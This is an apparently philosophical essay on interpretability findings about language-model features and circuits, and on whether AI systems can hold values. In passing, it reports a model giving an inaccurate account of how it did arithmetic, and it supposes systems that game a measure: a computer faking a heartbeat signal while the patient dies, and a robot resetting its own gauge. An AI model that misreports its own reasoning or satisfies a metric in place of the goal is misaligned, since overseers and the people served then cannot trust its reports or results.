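When researchers looked inside Othello-GPT, they had a complete list of what the board could contain, but no such list exists for a model trained on large parts of the web. They therefore need a way to discover what a language model represents without naming everything in advance. The most common approach is to break the model's internal activity into features, which are directions in that activity that each correspond to one property or thing.

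### How researchers find and change features

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Most artificial neurons in a layer respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

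A layer with only two neurons can represent three features, as long as they rarely occur together. The layer's activity is a point on a flat surface, and the features, A, B and C, can point in directions 120 degrees apart. When only A is active, at strength 1, the activity measures 1 along A and −0.5 along both B and C. If the network ignores negative values, only A registers, at the correct strength. When A and B are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel and each measures only 0.5. Real layers have far more neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

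To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It receives the model's activity x, turns it into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, and rebuilds the activity from them:

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. A typical formula for its error is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second part, the autoencoder could simply copy the activity. The total penalty is often lowest when each recurring ingredient has its own direction. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and choose a label for it.

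They can also change a feature's strength, which they call steering. To set feature i to a strength c, they replace the model's activity with

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

and let the model finish its computation. Setting c to zero removes the feature, and a large c amplifies it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. The best known corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz cite three findings about this feature to argue that it works much like a human concept.

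The feature responds to many kinds of reference to the bridge, including descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages, and photographs. It therefore groups very different inputs as presentations of one thing, which is half of what the broad definition of a concept requires. Another research group found a feature corresponding to eyes that responds to an even wider range of inputs, including the colon in ":)" and lines of computer code that would draw an eye.

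Templeton and colleagues found that the feature reaches full strength only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present, and responds weakly at most to similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco. This rules out the possibility that the feature is for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. The range of inputs it responds to could not rule that out, because a feature for either broader category would respond to the same inputs.

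A feature could have both properties without helping to produce the model's answers, so the researchers amplified this one. Claude began to steer conversations on any topic back to the bridge. At ten times the feature's normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature must therefore affect later stages of the model. The answer was also a mistake about the bridge, at least if training gave the feature the function of tracking the bridge, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires.

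However, ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. The experiment shows that the feature can influence answers, but it shows less about how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco. Weakening the feature during such answers would test this better. If a concept must also support conclusions, researchers have to show that one feature leads to others in a sensible way.

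### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features approximate what the original's neurons do. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the strongest contributions as a graph. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original and tested it by changing features in the original.

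In one example, the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but a model might have seen "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" together often enough to skip that step. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin".

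When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

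The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. It also bears on Gubelmann's claim that the reasons in a language model's text do not cause its conclusions. The intermediate fact appears nowhere in the text, yet changing the model's representation of it changes the conclusion. Gubelmann could object that the step from Texas to Austin is only a stored association, but most people have also memorised the capital of Texas, and we still say they work out the answer from the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

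Another experiment tested whether the parts of a thought can vary separately. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation used the same features in all three languages, while other features represented which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used. They could also make it give a synonym instead of an opposite, though this required six times the features' normal strength. This kind of recombination is necessary for generality, one of the proposed requirements for reasoning.

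### A diagnosis that nobody wrote down

In a medical example from the same study, the prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model has to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

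The model activated features that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia", to the condition's symptoms or to discussions of it, although the word does not occur in the prompt. Its pregnancy features contributed most to this activation, followed by its blood pressure features. The model also represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts as alternative diagnoses. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms that would support a preeclampsia diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

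| Step | Language model | Scan detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A written case, in which someone has already identified the symptoms | The brightness of each point in an image |
| Hypothesis | Preeclampsia, with gallbladder and bile duct disorders as alternatives | A tumour, the only condition its output covers |
| What the hypothesis leads to | Further symptoms to look for | Nothing |
| Output | A question about visual disturbances | 0.93 |
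| Effect of suppressing the hypothesis | A question that suits a different diagnosis | A different number |

At the first step, the detector does more than the language model. It finds signs of disease in raw measurements, whereas the model depends on people who examined the patient and wrote down what they found. From the second step on, the detector does nothing comparable, because its process ends with its estimate, while the model's unstated diagnosis affects what it outputs next. That effect is a small part of the inference on the checklist.

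MYCIN took similar steps using rules its programmers wrote, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the corresponding connections in training. Haiku's case is therefore direct evidence against the claim that a system trained on statistical regularities cannot have an internal state that works as a diagnosis.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is also an easy case with textbook symptoms. In a harder case, a 45-year-old man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model asked about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. Its features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness. But its features for a sudden blockage received only weak input from any listed symptom, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses,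 though a doctor who read only the answer might have assumed it had.

### How much of the computation the method captures

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words influence the current one, without explaining them. In the French version of the "small" example, an important step apparently happened in those patterns.

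So the case studies show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The method may have missed what the model did on the other three quarters of prompts, so the low success rate doesn't mean that the model used shortcuts on them.

The interventions only partly protect against mistakes, because some of the predicted effects on other features will appear even if the graph misdescribes the original model. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers. By that standard, the California swap and the suppressed diagnosis are among their better results.

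### Representations that a model can put into words

A model can represent Texas or preeclampsia without mentioning it, and it can also give a wrong answer when asked what it is doing. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

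Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity h at one layer affects the model's final layer, now and later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The words that an activity tends to make the model produce are then the highest-scoring ones in

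softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's ordinary table for turning its final activity into scores for words, and norm rescales the numbers. The averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one context by accident. A pattern that promotes the same word across many contexts is more likely to represent something the model could mention if the occasion arose.

The J-space is the researchers' name for the activity that can be described using only a few of these word-related directions at a time. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer, yet the model relies on it for much of its flexible reasoning. For example, if the model has to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appear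 in the J-space.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what this small part does. While the model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello", and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

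In these experiments, a single change altered the answers to several different questions, whereas in the Dallas case the researchers followed one representation to one answer. Anthropic illustrates the normal form of this flexibility with France. Once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency and continent. A representation that supports many conclusions comes much closer to what inferentialists mean by a concept than one that triggers a single response.

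The continued Spanish text also shows that the model can do a good deal without this system. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Much of what people admire in a chatbot's prose may therefore be weak evidence that it understands the subject.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts do not. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access in people, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic was studying its own model, so it helps that Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly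 available weights.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz organise such findings into three tiers of understanding. All three are based on the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected.

**Conceptual understanding** connects different presentations of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.

**State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting things the way they are connected in the world. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, and a separate route from "Michael Jordan" favours basketball. The model's weights store the link between Jordan and basketball. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also belongs to this tier, but it changes with every move.

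Lindsey and colleagues found that such knowledge also affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Features that lead it to decline seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented or obscure person, plays, the model responded that it could not find a record of him. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it named a seemingly random sport. Unlike MYCIN, Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has some information about its own limits, but that information is crude. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

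**Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. The main example is a 2023 study led by Nanda, in which a very small network learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

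The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A number a becomes a rotation by 2πka/113, where k is how many times the scale wraps around the circle, and the network adds two numbers by combining their rotations. Each possible answer c then gets a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The correct answer always scores highest, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. But with only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With k = 20, the answer 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 13, about 1.44 for 14 and about 1.58 for 30. The trained network combined five values of k, which separated the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

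The researchers switched off parts of the network at different points in training and found that the rule had started to form well before the jump. The network first memorised the examples, then built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect only after it discarded those answers. The training formula included a penalty for large weights, which favoured one compact rule over thousands of stored answers. Without such a penalty, the change did not occur.

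This is clear evidence that training on examples can produce a general rule. Whether the network *understands* addition is less clear. Like the imaginary program EQUATION, it contains the right relation, which would satisfy Dr Decode. But it answers only one type of question, and its rule stays fixed after training. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new rule on the spot, which the ARC puzzles require.

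A large language model can use the same arithmetic feature in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model had evidently memorised, as people do, that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5, and could use this fact in text that contained no written sum.

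### Whose concepts the labels describe

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that a network can do what people do without having developed the same concepts, contrary to a common assumption. For example, a network could reliably distinguish sweaters from shoes by fabric texture, which is not how people do it. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. A system with all and only human concepts would not make that mistake. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

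He also doubts that single neurons represent concepts, and proposes two tests. A part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Units in image classifiers did badly on both tests. In one influential study, researchers matched a unit to a concept if the image region that activated it overlapped by at least 4% with the region people had marked, and the best examples reached only about 30%. Removing such units usually had little effect.

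The research on features answers much of this second doubt, because researchers look for directions across many neurons and test the effects of changing them. The Texas and preeclampsia features pass both of his tests, at least for the prompts in question. His first doubt remains, since the small network gets every answer right by rotating angles, a way of adding that most people would never consider. But a system can have a concept that people don't share, if it uses that concept to group things and draw conclusions.

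Researchers may also label features with the concepts they expect to find. Freiesleben warns of confirmation bias when people interpret ambiguous images, and the same problem arises with text. A researcher who reads 20 passages that activate a feature may notice that they all concern preeclampsia but overlook that they all mention urgent treatment. Sparse autoencoders can also produce features that are statistical artefacts. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that the method can produce apparently interpretable features even from networks with random weights.

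The best safeguard against a wrong label is to choose the label first and then make a prediction that could fail. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. If the "Texas" group had represented large cities, replacing it with the "California" group would probably not have produced "Sacramento". But more than one label can fit a successful prediction. The "preeclampsia" group combines features for the word, the symptoms and the general topic, and perhaps "dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy" would describe it equally well. Testing more varied cases could narrow down the possible labels.

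### General rules among rules of thumb

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" in which memorised answers, shallow shortcuts and general rules operate at the same time, so higher mechanisms do not replace lower ones. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is one example. Another comes from tests of logic, in which researchers found a mechanism that handles the form of a simple argument correctly whatever its subject. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible, and they can override the first. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

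This could explain some of the strange results in tests of whether models can use the concepts they define. A model that states a rule and then breaks it may still have the rule, because a cruder mechanism could have produced the second answer. The same mixture also makes correct answers harder to interpret, since they may come from a shortcut even when the model has a better method.

People also use rules of thumb and accept bad arguments for conclusions they like. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice when they are doing this, override the shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They think language models do this far less, and that we should therefore be slower to trust them based on good answers.

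Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reaches a similar view from a general definition of understanding. He proposes that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing itself and supports good predictions. He argues that networks often meet these conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables do not match the natural ones, and their competence is spread over many pieces that each work locally, instead of following from a few principles. He thinks this is why the same system can do very well on one task and poorly on the next.

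Freeborn sets language models aside because they raise two separate questions, whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The swap from Spanish to French suggests that his description partly fits language models. The model used one representation to answer several questions about the language, which counts as some unification, but it kept writing Spanish while calling it French. In their commentary, Dehaene and colleagues note a milder split in people, who may reach for an object correctly while a visual illusion distorts what they report seeing.

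The same kind of test could show how unified a model's medical knowledge is. A doctor who gave up a diagnosis of preeclampsia would change her next question, her view of the danger to the baby, her choice of drugs and her judgment of how soon to deliver. Researchers could use existing methods to test whether all of those answers would change together in the model.

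## Whether valuing requires having something at stake

A doctor who suspects preeclampsia asks about the patient's vision because the answer could help save her and the baby. Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed the same question, but the experiment did not test the valuation part of the checklist, which is whether anything in the model treats the mother's death as bad. A model could know everything that doctors think is bad about a disease without valuing anything, much as a historian can know what medieval monks counted as sins without sharing their views. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge is enough to have the concept of disease, and whether a system with nothing to lose could ever value anything.

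### Whether the concept of disease contains a value

The philosopher Christopher Boorse thinks disease is a purely biological matter that doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a condition is bad. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), he says a condition is pathological if some part of the body performs its function at a statistically subnormal level for the patient's species, sex and age. A function is something a part does that promotes survival or reproduction. On this view, a person developing type 1 diabetes has a disease from the moment the first immune cell attacks the first insulin-producing cell in her pancreas, years before she notices anything.

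Jerome Wakefield agrees that every disorder involves a dysfunction, but in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014) he adds that the dysfunction must harm the person, and he regards harm as a value judgement. One of his examples is kidney donation. The missing kidney is a dysfunction, but donors live as long as comparable people, so Wakefield thinks doctors are literally right to tell them that donating does not compromise their health. Boorse replies that kidneys have a lot of spare capacity. Early kidney disease may not reduce overall function either, but nobody doubts that it is a disease.

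Boorse's best objection concerns people whose first symptom of heart disease is a fatal heart attack. No doctor would say such a person was in perfect health until he died. Wakefield could answer that a serious risk is already a harm, though he would then have to say how large a risk must be to count as a harm.

Boorse has a similar difficulty with the word "subnormal". In a group of 100,000 people, 1,000 have diseased kidneys if the lowest 1% in kidney function count as diseased, and 5,000 do if the lowest 5% count. *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* notes that choosing the cutoff seems to involve value judgements, which would undermine his claim that disease is value-free.

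Experts on prostate cancer have had to draw a line of this kind. Blood tests for prostate-specific antigen, introduced around 1990, led to many diagnoses of small tumours that would never have harmed the men who had them (Lalumera, 2023, *Conceptual Engineering of Medical Concepts*). These tumours count as malignant under the microscope because they can extend beyond the prostate and invade nerves, but they are not clinically dangerous. Between about 2012 and 2016, experts proposed calling the lowest grade "indolent lesions of epithelial origin", partly because the word "cancer" may have frightened patients into treatment that did more harm than good. Some American specialists preferred to keep the word and relabel the tumours as grade 1. Lalumera argues that experts could not choose between these options on the evidence alone, and that those who proposed dropping the word gave priority to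 avoiding harm.

But values can influence the choice of a definition without becoming part of it. Legislators had moral and practical reasons for setting the age of adulthood at 18, but applying the rule only requires knowing a person's age. A system could likewise learn which tumours experts now call cancer without sharing their concern about overtreatment.

On Boorse's view, a system could know what cancer is without valuing anything, and the valuation part of the checklist would be something doctors have in addition to the concept. On Wakefield's view, it could not, because classifying a condition as a disorder includes judging it harmful. A system might still sort conditions correctly by predicting which ones people consider harmful. But it would have Wakefield's concept only if knowing that people consider a condition harmful is enough to count as judging it harmful.

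### Treating a man of 88

David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be done, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Medicine has the same gap. Suppose a man of 88 has slow-growing prostate cancer. He can have treatment or choose watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor him and treat symptoms if they appear.

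To take invented figures, suppose treatment would lower his chance of dying of the cancer from 3% to 1%, but carry a 20% chance of lasting incontinence. Let *a* stand for how bad he thinks it would be to die of the cancer, and *b* for how bad he thinks incontinence would be. If nothing else matters to him, treatment is the better choice when

(0.03 − 0.01) × a > 0.20 × b,

or when *a* is more than ten times *b*. A man who wants above all to meet his first great-grandchild might put *a* at fifty times *b*, and should have the treatment. Another, who swims every morning and has made his peace with death, might put it at four times *b*, and should wait. The medical facts are the same for both men.

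A program could ask the patient for *a* and *b* and then do the sum. This does not close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since "he cares more about swimming" is a statement of fact. To reach a recommendation, the program also needs a principle such as "patients ought to get what best serves the things they care about", which its programmers can supply. In a case this simple, taking the patient's values as input is then enough to produce good advice, just as MYCIN could take a patient's allergies into account.

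It is less likely to be enough when the input is incomplete, and the input nearly always is. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that people cannot list everything that matters to them or say exactly how much each thing counts, because they are unaware of most of their values. He gives the example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would still want to eat. Our patient might say that he wants to live as long as possible, without considering that months of treatment would leave nobody to look after his wife.

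Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, imagines a computer in charge of a patient, where success is defined as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would see that the measure no longer tracked whether he was alive and would rush to check on him. She would not need a perfect definition of success, because she would be willing to revise any definition based on what happened to him.

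To bridge the gap as a good doctor does, a system would have to treat the patient's answers as evidence of what would be good for him, and look further when they seemed to leave something out. It would not have to share his tastes. His doctor may have no interest in swimming, but if it matters to him, she has to treat his being able to swim as a reason for her own choices.

### Applying "cruel" to new cases

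Recommending treatment and judging that something is harmful both use evaluative concepts. Philosophers call concepts such as *good* and *wrong* thin, and more specific ones such as *kind*, *selfish* and *cruel* thick, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. On one common analysis, a thick concept has two separable parts. To call an act cruel would be to say that it has certain plain features, perhaps that it causes suffering for no good purpose, and to condemn it for having them. A system could then learn to pick out the features and leave the condemning to others. ("Good purpose" is of course already evaluative, and it is surprisingly hard to find a replacement that isn't.)

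John McDowell attacked this picture in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He accepted for the sake of argument that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative way. If n(x) is a complete non-evaluative description of an act x, and C(x) is 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if it is not, then

n(x) = n(y) implies C(x) = C(y).

Cruel acts may have no non-evaluative feature in common. Pulling the legs off a spider is cruel, and so is inviting a lonely colleague to a party that does not exist, but a surgeon who cuts into a screaming man to save his life is not being cruel. Knowing half the list of cruel acts might not help someone outside the evaluative outlook guess the rest. Later writers describe this by calling evaluative concepts "shapeless" at the non-evaluative level.

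If McDowell is right, a person who had only the plain descriptions could learn which past acts people called cruel but would not know which new acts to call cruel. To know that, she would have to understand the point of the concept, either by sharing the concern behind it or by imagining having that concern. An anthropologist can learn what a community counts as blasphemous without believing in its gods, but she has to work out what the believers find offensive. The same should hold for "harm", and so for Wakefield's concept of disorder.

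If McDowell's argument is right, and language models neither share nor enter the human outlook, they should apply "cruel" well to cases like those in their training data but fail on new ones. A good test would describe unfamiliar acts in plain words, without giveaways such as blood or tears, and include acts that cause pain but are kind. It would also compare "cruel" with a non-evaluative concept, such as whether an act took place indoors, since models may do worse on any unfamiliar material. On McDowell's view, accuracy should drop more for "cruel" than for the other concept.

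We have reasons to doubt the prediction before testing it. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen says that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness and gave no positive argument for it. Väyrynen also points out that a concept is not shapeless if it follows a non-evaluative pattern, even one too complex to put into words. A network with billions of weights might learn such a pattern. Shapelessness may not be special to values, either. The things we call beliefs, for example, may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms.

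Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, distinguishes the claim that an outsider cannot copy the insiders' use of a concept from the weaker claim that an outsider is very unlikely to, because the relevant features are too hard to detect without making the evaluations oneself. The weaker claim allows for an exception if the outsider has vastly more examples than any person could study.

Suppose models do succeed on new cases. A defender of McDowell could say that the cases were not new enough, which is reasonable until the tests improve. She could also deny that the models were outsiders. Their training data are full of people calling acts cruel, explaining why, and arguing about borderline cases, so a model may have picked up the insiders' sense of which acts belong together. I see no easy way for her critics to rule this out, but she would then have to accept that a model can become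 an insider by training on text.

 If a model can enter the outlook by learning from text, then entering it does not require a life in which cruelty could hurt.

Finally, she could say that applying the word correctly is not the same as understanding it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this position on moral competence in general, holding that successful outputs in moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that normally lie behind a moral judgement. That may be true, but it gives up the prediction that made McDowell's argument interesting for AI, which was that a system without concern would make mistakes we could observe. If such a system can apply "cruel" as well as anyone, we need another argument to show what it is missing.

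### Why computers might not give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reads this remark through the work of Martin Heidegger, for whom people encounter things in the first place as mattering to their lives. On this reading, understanding anything requires caring and being able to take responsibility. Lemelin opposes "additive" theories, which treat care as something added to an understanding that could exist without it.

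If Lemelin is right, the checklist is misleading, because a system without valuation could not really have the other parts either. That claim seems too strong. A deeply depressed doctor who no longer cares about anything, including her patients, still knows what cancer is and how it spreads. Lemelin could reply that she learned this while she still cared, or that even in her depression things matter to her as losses. These replies make the claim more plausible for people, but they do not show that other kinds of system must also care in order to understand.

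Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's, gave a more specific account of where caring comes from. A living cell, unlike a stone, has to keep taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself to go on existing. Because its existence depends on its own activity, things can be good or bad *for* it. Jonas contrasted living things with machines such as a self-guiding torpedo, which serves a purpose but has none of its own.

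Heylighen uses evolutionary theory to develop a similar view. A river does nothing about a drought, but a thirsty animal searches for water, and even a bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls. An animal that relied on natural selection alone to correct its mistakes would die of them, so animals evolved internal substitutes for it, which Heylighen calls vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More complex animals can also imagine a danger and avoid it in advance.

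According to Heylighen, language models have no need to keep themselves going. If the power failed, a model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. He says that training on text and human feedback gives models "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values", because their preferences don't come from such a need. He accepts that models can imitate human value judgements very accurately.

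### Machines with something to lose

If valuing requires vulnerability, engineers might be able to build machines that are vulnerable. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and regulate their own condition. This self-regulation would be modeled on homeostasis, the process by which living bodies keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits they need to survive. Man and Damasio thought such machines might come to have an equivalent of feelings, and with it a reason of their own to prefer one action to another.

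A simple version could compare several measurements of the robot's body, hᵢ, with target values, hᵢ*, and calculate the total imbalance

D = Σ (hᵢ − hᵢ*)².

The robot would prefer whatever reduced D. If its battery were at 0.3, with a target of 0.8, and every other variable were at its target, D would be 0.25. Charging the battery to 0.7 would reduce D to 0.01.

Robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers when the battery runs low, but hardly anyone thinks they care whether they run out of power. Jonas could explain this by pointing out that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is still intact and will work again once somebody charges it, while an animal that has starved to death cannot be revived with food. Man and Damasio's robots would be closer to the animal, at least if serious damage to them were permanent.

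Even so, such a robot could bring D to zero by resetting its battery gauge to 0.8. Spivak sees the same problem for an AI system that looked after its own servers. It would have to want the servers to be all right, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered by a fault. He bets that people will eventually build machines that care, but he does not know how to specify this requirement. He suggests that evolution has made the signals hard for animals to override, because organisms that could easily silence them did not survive.

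Having stakes of this kind would also not be enough to meet the valuation part of the checklist, which requires treating cancer as bad for the *patient*. A robot that protected its own battery might not care whether a patient has cancer. Cancer cells themselves meet Jonas's condition quite well, since they take in nutrients, rebuild themselves and die if they stop, but what is good for them can kill the patient.

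### Preferences without a life to protect

On a functional account, to value something is to have a stable inner state that makes one choose in its favour, weigh it against other things and adjust when circumstances change. The system's history and material do not matter. Heylighen's definition of values as "systematic preferences" is close to this, and he grants that AI systems have values in that sense, but he denies that anything feels good or bad to them. A functionalist can agree and say that feeling is a separate question.

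If valuing requires only a stable preference that guides action, then a thermostat values 20°C. The functionalist therefore needs a stricter test, and Spivak's heartbeat example suggests one. A system values the patient, and not merely the signal, if it stops relying on the signal when it learns that the signal no longer reflects the patient's condition, and then does something about that condition. A thermostat fails this test because it shuts off the heat when a candle warms its sensor, even if the room is still cold. A model that could report that death is bad but whose choices never depended on it would also fail. This stricter account captures much of what Spivak means by care, although he would say that it still leaves out the wanting.

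The functional account also makes part of Heylighen's contrast testable. He says acquired preferences lack the "persistence, flexibility and normative force" of biological values. Researchers can measure persistence and flexibility in models' behaviour. Only normative force, the power of a value to give its owner a real reason to act, seems to need a philosophical argument.

An appeal to evolution does not supply that argument. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was good for them, just as a training algorithm changes a model whether or not the change is good for the model. If values were genuine only when they helped us reproduce, a person who uses contraception or dies for a cause would be acting on values that are not genuine. Many human values are also learned, and someone who learned honesty from her parents' praise and disapproval is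 no less honest than someone born with a dislike of lying. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning, the method behind training on human feedback, as a form of vicarious selection that first evolved in brains.

Heylighen can still point to a present difference between people and language models, whatever its origin. A person can be hurt and will die without food, and neither is true of a language model. This is Jonas's point, and the argument about origins does not affect it. To assess it, we need a case in which someone values something despite having nothing to lose.

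A doctor might work for an hour to save an unconscious stranger at the roadside, changing her method when the first one fails, even though nobody is watching, she will never learn whether he lived, and she has no fear of blame if he dies. She obviously values his survival, though her own life would go on much the same without him. She could still value it if she were terminally ill and expected to die within days, so that nothing she did served her own continued existence.

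Valuing something therefore does not require that one's own survival or welfare depend on it. Someone who thinks valuing requires stakes will answer that the doctor is still a living being. She has been in pain and afraid of death, and she can care about the stranger only because her own life has taught her what he stands to lose. This claim is much weaker than the original one, since it requires the doctor to have had something of her own at stake, but not in everything she values.

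It is also unclear what the background contributes. If the doctor needed it to learn what harm is, the question is whether a system could learn the same thing from what people have written about being ill and afraid. If she needed it for motivation, a counterexample would be a system that had no vulnerability of its own but went on protecting patients even when nobody had asked it to. The defender could insist that such a system would still not really care, because only vulnerable beings care. But that would settle the dispute by definition, and it would make no difference to how the system treated the stranger.

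## Evidence on values in language models

A language model might describe or apply human values without holding any. A historian, for example, can describe the values of medieval monks if she knows what they counted as sins. She can apply those values if she can also work out what the monks would have thought of a case that none of their books mention. She holds them only if they guide what she does herself. Few experiments separate describing, applying and holding values, so a result that looks like evidence that a model holds values may only show that it can describe them.

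### Moral performance and moral competence

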